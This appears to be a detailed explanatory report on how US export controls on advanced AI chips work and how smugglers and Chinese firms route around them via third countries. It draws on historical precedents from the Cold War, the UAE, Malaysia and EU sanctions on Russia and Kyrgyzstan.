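# AI chip smuggling through third countries and US export restrictions on partner states

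## How US chip controls work and where third countries come in

The United States restricts exports of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, especially to China. Smugglers evade these controls, often by buying the chips in third countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and sending them on. Chinese companies can also rent computing power remotely from chips that stay in third countries. Both routes run through US partner states, so attempts to close them usually restrict those states too.

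The controls date from October 2022. They cover AI chips, meaning processors above a set level of computing power, such as the H100 and its successors from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues the licences and enforces both.

The stated reasons for the controls are military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants them to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. By 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the agency had added cyber-espionage and disinformation to its list of dangers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting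 GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a broader aim of limiting what Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI of any kind, including civilian uses. The two aims are hard to separate in practice because the same chip can rank products for an online shop or help design a missile, and its hardware doesn't show which it will be used for. The rules therefore depend on how powerful a chip is, where it goes and who gets it.

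### How the rules measure a chip

The regulatory yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS set out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

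Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the H100. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that saves work when many of the numbers are zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. The rule counts only the lower speed, about 990 trillion. That figure already counts each step as two operations, so it includes the formula's factor of 2, and the result is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the H100 runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

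A chip falls under the strictest category if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 can also fall into the category if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without this test, a manufacturer could stay under the limit by splitting the same computing power across smaller chips. Weaker chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres stay outside the category.

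### Why US law claims to follow a chip abroad

Export controls cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, which BIS defines in Part 734 of its regulations. Sending a server from California to Singapore is an export, and shipping it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export. If a Malaysian data centre then hands it to another Malaysian company or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, even if the server stays in the same building. A shipment that only passes through Singapore on its way to Shanghai is legally an export to China.

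The United States claims authority over chips after their first sale on two grounds. The first is that goods from the United States remain under US export rules wherever they are. This alone would miss many AI chips, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100 for Nvidia. The second is the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also covers them if the plant that made them, or any equipment essential to production there, including testing machines, is itself a product of such technology. Advanced chip plants depend heavily on American tools and software, so the rule covers nearly all of their output, as well as computers that contain the chips. For AI chips, it applies to any destination.

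According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, many re-exports of goods covered by US rules need no licence. A trader in Singapore can generally ship an H100 server to an ordinary Japanese company without one. The same trader needs a US licence to send it to Shenzhen, whatever Singapore's own law requires, because complying with one country's rules does not excuse breaking the other's.

The United States can write rules for a server in Johor, Malaysia, by itself, but it needs the host government's help to find out whether anyone obeys them. BIS may check a buyer before it grants a licence and inspect the goods after delivery, but under its own regulations its officials are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. An American inspector in Malaysia has none of the powers of a Malaysian customs officer.

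### What a licence requirement does

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, and the chip rules name Macau separately. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns, and AI chip exports to most of them have also required a licence since 2023. Singapore and Malaysia are in none of these groups. A separate licence requirement has applied to them only since November 2026, when it was also introduced for Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

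The controls depend on a company's ownership as well as its location. A company needs a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a licence, just as its parent in Beijing does.

The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of sale. An applicant can expect a licence under a presumption of approval, unless something is wrong, and a refusal under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. BIS can change the policy without changing the licence requirement, as it did for China in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case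 review. These include Nvidia's H200, which has the processing power of an H100 and more memory.

An exporter seeking a licence to ship H200 chips to China must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and its shipments to China may not exceed half of its shipments to the US market. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list users in China and several other countries who will have remote access to the chips. Only exports from the United States qualify. A reseller in Singapore that wants to send H200s to China still faces a presumption of denial, as does a Chinese company that wants them for a data centre in Malaysia.

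A licence requirement can also delay a sale that BIS never refuses. BIS estimates that the application form takes about half an hour to fill in, but the exporter may not ship until BIS answers. One company that commented on the 2022 controls asked for statistics on pending applications, applications returned without action and licences with restrictive conditions. BIS replied that the law requires it to keep most licensing information confidential. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether an officially lenient policy is lenient in practice, which matters to a partner state that has been promised quick approval.

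### An ordinary sale, and where control weakens

A lawful sale begins with a few companies that know one another. Nvidia designs the chip, TSMC fabricates it, and TSMC or a specialist contractor packages it. BIS controls this stage tightly by requiring the manufacturer to presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest category unless an approved source, such as a vetted designer, vouches that it does not; the end customer's word is not enough.

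The H100 then goes into a server, usually with three or seven others. Nvidia sells complete eight-chip machines under its own name and also supplies the hardware to other server makers. A server maker may sell directly to a large cloud company, in which case everyone knows who the customer is. It may also sell to a distributor, who sells to a smaller reseller, who sells to a data centre. Control begins to weaken here because the server maker knows the distributor but may have only a form identifying the later buyers. The freight forwarder that moves the crates and the bank that moves the money each see one part of the deal.

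Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes warning signs these intermediaries should notice, including a forwarder named as the final customer, a payment from a company missing from the shipping papers, and a buyer with no history in computing. Sellers can also check whether a buyer has enough electricity to run the chips. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so a thousand eight-chip servers can need up to 5.6 megawatts for the processors alone. A buyer who orders that many and cannot name a building with the power supply is probably not the real user. This check only works if the seller asks about the building, which may lose them the order.

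Control is weakest after delivery. The operator may rent the servers to customers the chipmaker has never heard of, and those customers may rent them out again. The operator may also sell the servers a year later. A new owner or use can require a new licence, but the original seller has no part in that decision and may never learn of it.

### Three ways around the rules

Physical diversion is smuggling in the everyday sense. The paperwork lists a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand, but the servers go to China, either directly or after a stay in the supposed buyer's warehouse. This is plainly illegal. An inspector can discover that the servers are missing from the data centre where the paperwork places them, provided somebody lets the inspector in and the operator has not displayed other equipment instead.

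A Chinese company can instead buy through a foreign subsidiary and keep the chips abroad. The purchase needs a licence that BIS will presumptively refuse, so a buyer trying to avoid refusal has to hide its ownership, for instance behind a local partner or a chain of holding companies. Counting servers does not reveal this, since they are all where they should be. Evidence of who owns the buyer is in company registers and shareholder agreements, many of them beyond the reach of US authorities.

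Remote access can let a Chinese company use restricted chips even when their ownership complies with the rules. For example, a Malaysian company with no Chinese shareholders buys the chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a customer in Shanghai, who trains a model on them over the internet. The regulations were written for the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge, but here the chips stay in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would bring remote access expressly under export law, though Morrison Foerster considered BIS's existing powers already broad. BIS used those powers in November 2026 to require licences for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Detecting a breach requires records of who the operator's customers are and how much computing they use, which normally only the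 operator has.

### The seller, the chip or the country

A government that wants to close these routes can regulate one of three things. The first is the seller, which here includes everyone from server makers to companies that rent out computing time. The government can require sellers to investigate their customers and punish those that don't. Only this approach reaches remote access directly, but it depends on companies policing their own paying customers. The second is the chip. The government can cap the performance of chips that may be sold or require a built-in way to check their location. A location check would expose a server that had been moved to China, but not one in Malaysia that a customer in Shanghai uses remotely.

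The United States can also require a licence for everything shipped to a particular country. Officials then see each large order before it ships, even if they have no reason to suspect the buyer. But honest buyers need a licence too. Since November 2026, for example, a Malaysian university has needed US permission to buy a server that a German university can order without it.

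## How earlier export controls dealt with transit countries

The United States was trying to stop diversion through friendly countries decades before AI chips existed. It usually offered those countries easier trade if they adopted export controls, or threatened them with more paperwork if they didn't. Since 2022, the European Union has faced the same problem with countries whose traders resell European goods to Russia. Several transit countries passed laws while under pressure. It is harder to establish whether fewer goods got through, and the best data comes from the Russian case.

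### The Cold War: easier licensing for neutral states

From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members were Japan and most NATO states. They agreed on common lists of goods, and each government applied the lists through its own law.

Neutral countries had made no such promise. A company in Sweden or Austria could lawfully buy an American computer and then try to resell it to the Soviet bloc. In November 1983, West German and Swedish officials seized parts of an advanced American VAX computer system on its way to the Soviet Union. The paperwork listed a buyer in South Africa. American law already covered such re-exports, but only foreign officials could open the containers.

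The United States therefore made separate arrangements with countries outside the committee. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, listed Australia, New Zealand, Austria, Switzerland and Sweden among these countries and noted that the degree of cooperation varied.

Congress added a reward in section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, which BIS printed with its *Export Administration Regulations* (2001). If a country outside CoCom agreed to restrictions comparable in practice to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to treat exports to that country as it treated exports to members, so fewer sales needed an individual licence. In return, the country had to control its own exports and re-exports of the listed goods and give suppliers some assurance about where the goods would stay. Switzerland, for example, issued import certificates for this purpose.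 The United States came to treat Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland as cooperating countries.

Several conditions favoured this bargain. The neutral states had competent customs services, their industries wanted American technology that they could not easily buy elsewhere, and they gave up only part of their eastern trade. A country that tightened its controls could expect better treatment, but Washington was more cautious with its rewards than the law allowed. The Act required the President to certify CoCom members and cooperating countries whose controls met set standards, and most exports to a certified country would then need no licence. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* reported in 1991 that the executive branch had not yet certified any country.

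### 2007: a list of "destinations of diversion concern"

By the time CoCom disbanded in 1994, concern was shifting from the Soviet Union to states such as Iran, Pakistan and Libya, and to the ports through which they bought goods. Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), was the best known of these ports. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of nuclear and missile technology, documented more than two decades of diversion through the UAE to India, Iran, Pakistan and other countries. Its *Comments on the U.S. Commerce Department’s Proposed Country Group C*, from March 2007, said that the diversion was continuing and that the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sent most of its goods through the UAE.

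The letter responded to a plan that BIS had published about two weeks earlier. In *Country Group C* (2007), the agency proposed to fill an empty slot in its lettered country groups with "Destinations of Diversion Concern". It would choose them by the volume of goods passing through, the weakness of their export controls, their record of failing to stop diversion, and their government's unwillingness or inability to help the United States intercept shipments. The government also should not be directly involved in the diversion. BIS was evidently thinking of countries whose authorities let smuggling happen, which could include countries on good terms with Washington.

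A listed country would probably have faced more licence requirements and stricter reviews, and BIS warned that extra checks on buyers could delay approvals. BIS presented these burdens as a way to make transit hubs strengthen their own controls. It had already spent years offering training, legal advice and resident export-control officers.

The notice named no country, but few readers doubted which one it meant. The Export Law Blog's *Coming Soon* (2007), a commentary by practitioners, took the UAE to be the main target and described the agency as coy for writing only that licensing policy would "likely" change. Comments by Christopher Padilla, the Commerce Department official who signed the notice, supported that reading. The blog reported his warning that the United States would take unspecified steps unless the UAE adopted and implemented export controls within months. He added that American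 officials had discussed the matter with the Emirates for years and had provided technical help.

In March 2007, a month after the notice, Padilla told US officials that the UAE would not be on the list, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by the Export Law Blog. The newspaper took this as a sign of close cooperation between the two governments. BIS never completed the proposal.

### Did the threat produce the Emirati law?

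The UAE adopted a federal export-control law later in 2007. American pressure is a plausible cause, because the law came within months of an explicit deadline, after years of talks and technical assistance had not produced one.

But the UAE got its reprieve in March, before it had the law, so fear of Group C does not seem to be the whole explanation. The Emirates may have promised a law in exchange for the reprieve, or they may have expected the threat to return if they did nothing. They also had reasons to act that did not come from Washington. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 had required every state to control exports that could help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, and the exposure of the Khan network had embarrassed Dubai in particular. The American threat most likely determined when the UAE acted, but it is less likely to explain why the UAE adopted export controls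 at all.

Evidence on enforcement is thinner. In May 2008, a Senate statement in the Congressional Record (2008) still cited the UAE as a route by which dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, had reached Iran. The statement gave no dates for the shipments, so some or all of them may have preceded the law. It also named Britain as a route, though Britain had long had a developed system of export controls. Determined smugglers can get goods through countries with good laws too, so a single case is a poor test of whether a new law works.

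### 2010: the Iran sanctions act and Malaysia

Congress revived the idea of a list in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA). Title III of the act required the Director of National Intelligence to identify countries through which sensitive goods were reaching Iran. The President was then to designate a country as a destination of diversion concern if its government allowed substantial diversion. Exporting those goods to that country would require a licence, with a presumption of denial. As before, a country could avoid the penalty by taking steps to build or strengthen its controls, since the President could then hold off on designating it, but the penalty was now heavier. No president is known to have designated a country under the act.

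Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in the same year. Until then it had no single law covering strategic exports, and this gap became notorious when investigators found that a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for the Khan network. The act required permits to export listed goods or ship them through Malaysia to another country. It also covered brokers who arranged such deals. In 2025 Malaysia used the act to require permits for the onward shipment of American AI chips.

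Malaysia's parliament passed the act in April 2010, and President Obama signed CISADA on 1 July, so the dates don't fit well with the claim, sometimes made, that CISADA caused the Malaysian law. Malaysian officials could have anticipated the American bill, since Congress was already debating it and the unfinished 2007 proposal had shown what Washington might do. They also had to comply with the UN resolution, and had an interest in good relations with the Obama administration and in staying attractive to high-tech investors. American pressure was one of several reasons for the law, but the sequence of events doesn't show that the threat of designation was the main one.

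The United States never carried out either threat. The threats may have worked well enough that it didn't need to. It is equally possible that Washington was unwilling to punish useful partners and that the partners knew this. The UAE's early reprieve is consistent with both explanations.

### What the Russian trade data show

Export controls faced a much larger test after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU, the United States and their allies banned exports of goods useful to the Russian military, and traders in countries that had not joined the bans began supplying Russia instead.

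Economists compare two trade flows because they usually cannot follow a single machine from a German factory to a Russian one. If European exports to Armenia of a product banned from sale to Russia jump soon after the ban, and Armenian exports of it to Russia also jump, resale is the most likely explanation. The method works best for small economies with no obvious use for the goods. It can miss goods that cross the border under a false description, and it cannot show who in the chain knew what.

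*Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* (2024), published by Germany's ifo Institute, examined goods critical to Russia's economy or arms industry. In 2022, exports of these goods to Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Turkey were 50 times as high as a benchmark based on those countries' exports of general goods to the whole world in 2019. The institute concluded that sanctions evasion was very probable. Because the benchmark covers different goods and destinations, the factor of 50 shows that the trade was abnormal but does not measure how much European equipment reached Russia.

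In *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) found that direct exports from the EU to Russia stopped once gaps in the first bans were closed, but goods kept arriving by indirect routes. They estimated that the combined effect was equivalent to an increase of only 19 per cent in the cost of trading, whereas a fully enforced ban would have made the trade prohibitively expensive.

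Indirect exports ran at between 13 and 24 per cent of the pre-war average until January 2024, Eunews (2026) reported from the same research. After stronger enforcement and political pressure on the intermediary countries in early 2024, they fell to 8 per cent of their pre-war level, a drop of more than a third even from the low end of the earlier range.

This is the best evidence that pressure on transit countries can reduce diversion, but it does not show which pressure reduced it. In December 2023 the United States had threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. A bank in Istanbul might refuse a payment for fear of losing its access to dollars, regardless of what the Turkish government had promised the EU. The decline may also have begun earlier. *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* (2025), by three of the same researchers, reported that violations were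 more widespread in 2022 than in 2023, according to the University of Würzburg.

Most of what was left ran through four places. Turkey carried 36 per cent of it, China 23 per cent, Hong Kong 16 per cent and the UAE 10 per cent, according to Eunews. In the American campaign of 2007, the UAE had been the country that needed a law, and Padilla had praised Hong Kong's programme against diversion. Both had export-control laws by the time of the war in Ukraine. But both apply UN sanctions and not the EU's, so a trader who sends European electronics from Dubai to Moscow may not be breaking any Emirati rule. A transit country's law helps only with goods and destinations that the country has agreed to control.

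### Where the trade went

In *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), which covers the period up to the end of 2025, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, judged the sanctions largely effective at stopping direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most, but found that circumvention persisted. Total trade in goods between the EU and Russia fell from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025, according to *Too late, too narrow* (2026), The Brussels Times' report on the audit. A fall in European exports doesn't prove that Russia couldn't get the goods, however. Russia bought more from countries such as China and India, and paid more for dual-use goods from outside the EU. European parts were still turning up in newly made Russian missiles and drones.

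The auditors described companies supplying banned goods from subsidiaries in third countries, which a study of European exports would miss because the goods were not exported from the EU. They cited research by the Kyiv School of Economics that traced 44 per cent of goods exported to Russia from non-sanctioning countries to subsidiaries of Western companies. Other exporters still shipped from the EU but looked for borders with looser customs checks. Baltic customs offices asked for more documents before letting sanctioned goods leave than offices in Italy and Bulgaria did.

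*The Madness of EU Transshipments to Russia* (Brooks, 2026) is much more pessimistic than the work of Scheckenhofer and colleagues at ifo. Robin Brooks, an economist who has followed these flows since the invasion, argued in June 2026 that resale of German and Italian goods was continuing unabated, and blamed companies' influence over EU policy. He points to the surge in exports to places like Kyrgyzstan, while Scheckenhofer and colleagues looked specifically at banned military goods. Both may be right if traders gave up the most closely watched products and kept selling the rest.

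The value of a partial reduction also depends on the product. A missile needs only a handful of foreign chips, so Russia can keep building missiles on a small fraction of its former imports. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of AI chips, so cutting the supply of those chips by half or more could matter a great deal even if smuggling never stopped.

### The EU bans exports to a transit country

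In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban the sale of particular goods to an entire third country. Officials called it a measure of last resort, according to *EU Aims Sanctions 'Anti-circumvention Tool' at Kyrgyzstan* (2026), and did not use it for almost three years. Instead, they listed individual companies and sent a special envoy to persuade governments. The envoy had little to offer in return because the mandate did not allow financial incentives, The Brussels Times reported. American negotiators, by contrast, had been able to promise easier access to technology under Section 5(k).

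The EU used the power for the first time on 23 April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) bases the case on trade in "common high priority" items, the goods whose resale to Russia worries the EU most. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyz imports of these items from the EU were almost 800 per cent higher than before the war, and Kyrgyz exports of them to Russia were 1,200 per cent higher. The regulation gives no absolute amounts for either flow, so the percentages show a suspicious pattern but not how much Russia depended on this trade.

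The ban covers machining centres, which cut metal precisely enough for weapons parts, and equipment for sending and routing data, which Russia can use in field communications and to receive signals from drones. The Council also had to show that the Kyrgyz authorities were at fault. It concluded that they had neither adopted nor enforced sufficient measures, despite repeated requests and technical talks, and that the risk of circumvention was "systematic and persistent".

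Kyrgyzstan is an unusually convenient route because it belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc led by Russia. In *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*, bne IntelliNews questioned whether the EU's ban would stop the traders or only push them towards new methods. The ban does not apply to Kazakhstan or Armenia, which belong to the same bloc.

In its *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, the European Commission denied that it was sanctioning a third country and promised Kyrgyzstan further guidance and technical help. Seven weeks after the ban, the EU held a full-day seminar in Bishkek for Kyrgyz companies, banks and logistics operators, according to Bland's *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Kyrgyz foreign ministry expressed regret and pointed to its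 continuing negotiations with Brussels and the information it had supplied. According to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026), the complaint was that the EU's actions contradicted the partnership it professed. Partner states have since made a similar complaint about American chip rules.

Politics inside the EU also delayed the ban. Sanctions need the agreement of every member state, and Hungary's government blocked the package containing the ban until Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost an election in mid-April, according to bne IntelliNews. The United States can impose a licence requirement without its allies' agreement. It can also claim authority over a re-export from Bishkek, whereas the EU says its sanctions do not apply outside its jurisdiction and mainly restricts what European companies may do.

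The EU has since extended the approach. In July 2026 it added 51 more companies and other bodies to its list for tighter export restrictions, some of them in Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and the UAE, according to *21st package of sanctions*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) also gave the EU the power to ban dealings with all cryptocurrency providers in a chosen third country. In November the Commission proposed using that power against Kyrgyzstan, BlackSeaNews reported.

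Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, told journalists that Ukraine wants the EU to ban exports to more countries, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine exposes how Russia still gets around EU sanctions* (2026). The obvious candidates, mainland China and Hong Kong, are much harder to confront. Together they accounted for 39 per cent in the ifo figures, while Kyrgyzstan was not among the four largest routes. At a briefing covered by the UK Defence Journal's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan but China question remains unanswered*, experts acknowledged that they did not know whether the EU could ever use such a ban against China.

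## 2022 to 2024: the first country restrictions and the first smuggling reports

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to China and left most other countries free to buy. Sellers needed a licence to send the chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected to refuse most applications. The rules covered the whole country partly because older controls on particular uses had become hard to apply. Those controls require a licence only if the seller knows that a product will go into, for example, a missile programme. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the arms industry, made such uses difficult to recognise. A seller can more easily find out which country a chip is going to.

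The 2022 rule prohibited a trader in Singapore from sending the chips on to Shenzhen without a licence, but the trader did not need a licence to buy them. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary generally did not need one either, if it kept the chips outside China. The main exception was organisations on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers who need licences for American goods. The rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. A subsidiary that was not on the list could build a data centre abroad with chips that its parent could not import.

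### The market in Shenzhen

Within eight months, reporters found restricted chips for sale in China. Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023) described shops in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, that did not advertise the chips but sold them to customers who asked discreetly. Two vendors told Reuters that they could get small numbers of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, for $20,000 each, about twice the usual price. The sales did not break Chinese law. According to Analytics Vidhya's summary of the reporting, some of the stock was left over from large American orders, and some came through companies registered in India, Taiwan and Singapore.

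The high price suggests that the controls had made chips scarce without making them unobtainable. A university laboratory could manage with a few chips at $20,000 each, but a company training a leading model needed thousands. In 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent" and might grow. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, said this should surprise nobody, citing China's long record of diverting American technology and the $5 billion that Chinese technology companies had just spent on orders for chips they could still buy legally.

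Some Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips because they could rent access to them. iFlyTek, a blacklisted speech-recognition company, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) cited reports that blacklisted organisations, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had gained access to chips through a mix of smuggling and cloud rental.

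### October 2023: licences for about 40 more countries

The United States began restricting sales to other countries before it announced a general rule. In the quarter ending in July 2023, the government told Nvidia it needed licences to sell some A100s and H100s to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing at the end of August but did not name the countries or give a reason, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* (2023).

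BIS published the general rule in October, and it took effect on 17 November. It required a licence for AI chips going to any country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. The law firm Skadden, in *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023), put the number of newly affected countries at about 40. They included Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies, all five Central Asian republics, and Vietnam. Israel was exempt because it was in A:6 as well as D:4.

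The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had drawn up these groups without chip smuggling in mind, but now used them to identify places from which chips might reach China. The groups, listed in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, put Turkmenistan among the countries of concern but not Singapore, where Shenzhen's vendors were already finding chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it added countries to the list mainly to make it harder to divert chips to China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. The Gulf states fit that description better than most of the other countries on the list. BIS also cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

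The terms for the new countries were fairly mild on paper. BIS would presume approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Exporters could send some less powerful chips to D:1 and D:4 countries without a licence, but to send them to China they had to notify BIS and give it 25 days to object. A temporary general licence let factories in the new countries keep assembling and testing AI chips for customers elsewhere.

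China itself faced a tighter limit on chips. The 2022 rule had included a threshold for how fast chips exchange data with one another, and Nvidia had designed models for China that stayed below it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped this threshold after finding that such chips could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the changes closed loopholes and that she expected to update the rules at least once a year.

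Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other affected markets had supplied about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but that the company expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the lost sales. Because other buyers were waiting for the same chips, suppliers had little reason to wait for licences to sell to the newly restricted countries.

### The headquarters test

Even outside the licensed countries, AI chip sales now required a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and BIS would presume denial. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, which could order H100s freely in 2022, could no longer do so. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers in other countries to train their models.

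The test applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of the buyer's connection to one of these places, and a chain of holding companies could hide that connection. BIS evidently foresaw this problem, because it asked the public how to define a headquarters and whether exporters could get the information needed to apply the test.

The rule still did not cover most chip rentals. BIS asked cloud companies whether they could identify customers training powerful models and what further rules might be workable, but it did not yet impose any.

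### Larger deals in 2024

By 2024 the sellers in Shenzhen were describing a much bigger business. In *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, an August 2024 investigation for *The New York Times*, Swanson and Fu reported that one vendor received orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another businessman said he had recently shipped servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging an April delivery for $103 million, or roughly $50,000 per chip including the servers. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the servers had probably evaded them before leaving Hong Kong.

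The photographs and the message make the story credible, but they come from the seller and do not prove that every chip arrived. Purchase records from Chinese institutions are stronger evidence. C4ADS (2024), a Washington research group that worked with the newspaper, reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the buyers were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large universities or laboratories.

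The investigations also showed how intermediaries kept the trade going. In one case, Chinese executives got round US restrictions by founding a new company, which became a leading Chinese supplier of AI servers and worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing, though this does not establish that they were the same machines. Vietnam was one of the countries to which chip exports had required a licence since November 2023.

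Nvidia said it complied with the controls and could not track products after sale, and the reporters found no evidence that the banned chips had come directly from the company. Nobody knew the size of the trade. Later estimates for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

### G42 and the Gulf

The licence requirement gave Washington leverage in the Gulf. The UAE wanted to become a leading AI power, and its main company in the field, G42 of Abu Dhabi, needed American chips. G42 also used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer under US sanctions, and had invested in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was the UAE's national security adviser. American officials worried that advanced technology would pass through G42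 to China.

In December 2023, weeks after the new rule took effect, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The following month G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

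Microsoft announced in April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in a binding agreement. In an interview in May, Smith said that G42 would have to check who was using the technology and keep Chinese companies from training models with it. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London without relying on Emirati courts.

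The United States gained a lot from a licence requirement that was only a few months old. G42, a company close to the Emirati leadership, had agreed to remove Chinese equipment, sell Chinese investments and tie its business to an American supplier. An ordinary export licence would have covered particular chips without changing the company's other relationships. The threat of losing access to Nvidia's chips was probably decisive, since China had no comparable supply to offer. But G42 also had commercial reasons to agree, because it gained capital and a partner with a worldwide cloud business.

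Critics in Congress doubted the promises would hold. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that lawmakers had received no comprehensive briefing and questioned whether the safeguards could withstand Chinese espionage. The deal's next phase could involve sending the UAE advanced chips and possibly AI model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. In July, McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese connections before the deal went further.

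They had reason to worry about enforcement. The governments had not published the full agreement, and Microsoft would police a partner in which it had just invested. G42's chairman was also a senior member of the Emirati government, which was providing assurances about the company. Supporters answered that a refusal would push the Gulf towards Chinese technology. That was a reasonable long-term concern, but it was less pressing in 2024, when Chinese companies were paying smugglers for Nvidia chips.

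The agreement did not bring quick approvals either. At the end of May 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials had slowed licences for large chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security implications of AI projects there. The presumption of approval was still in the regulations, but a Gulf buyer could meet the published conditions and still not know when its chips would arrive.

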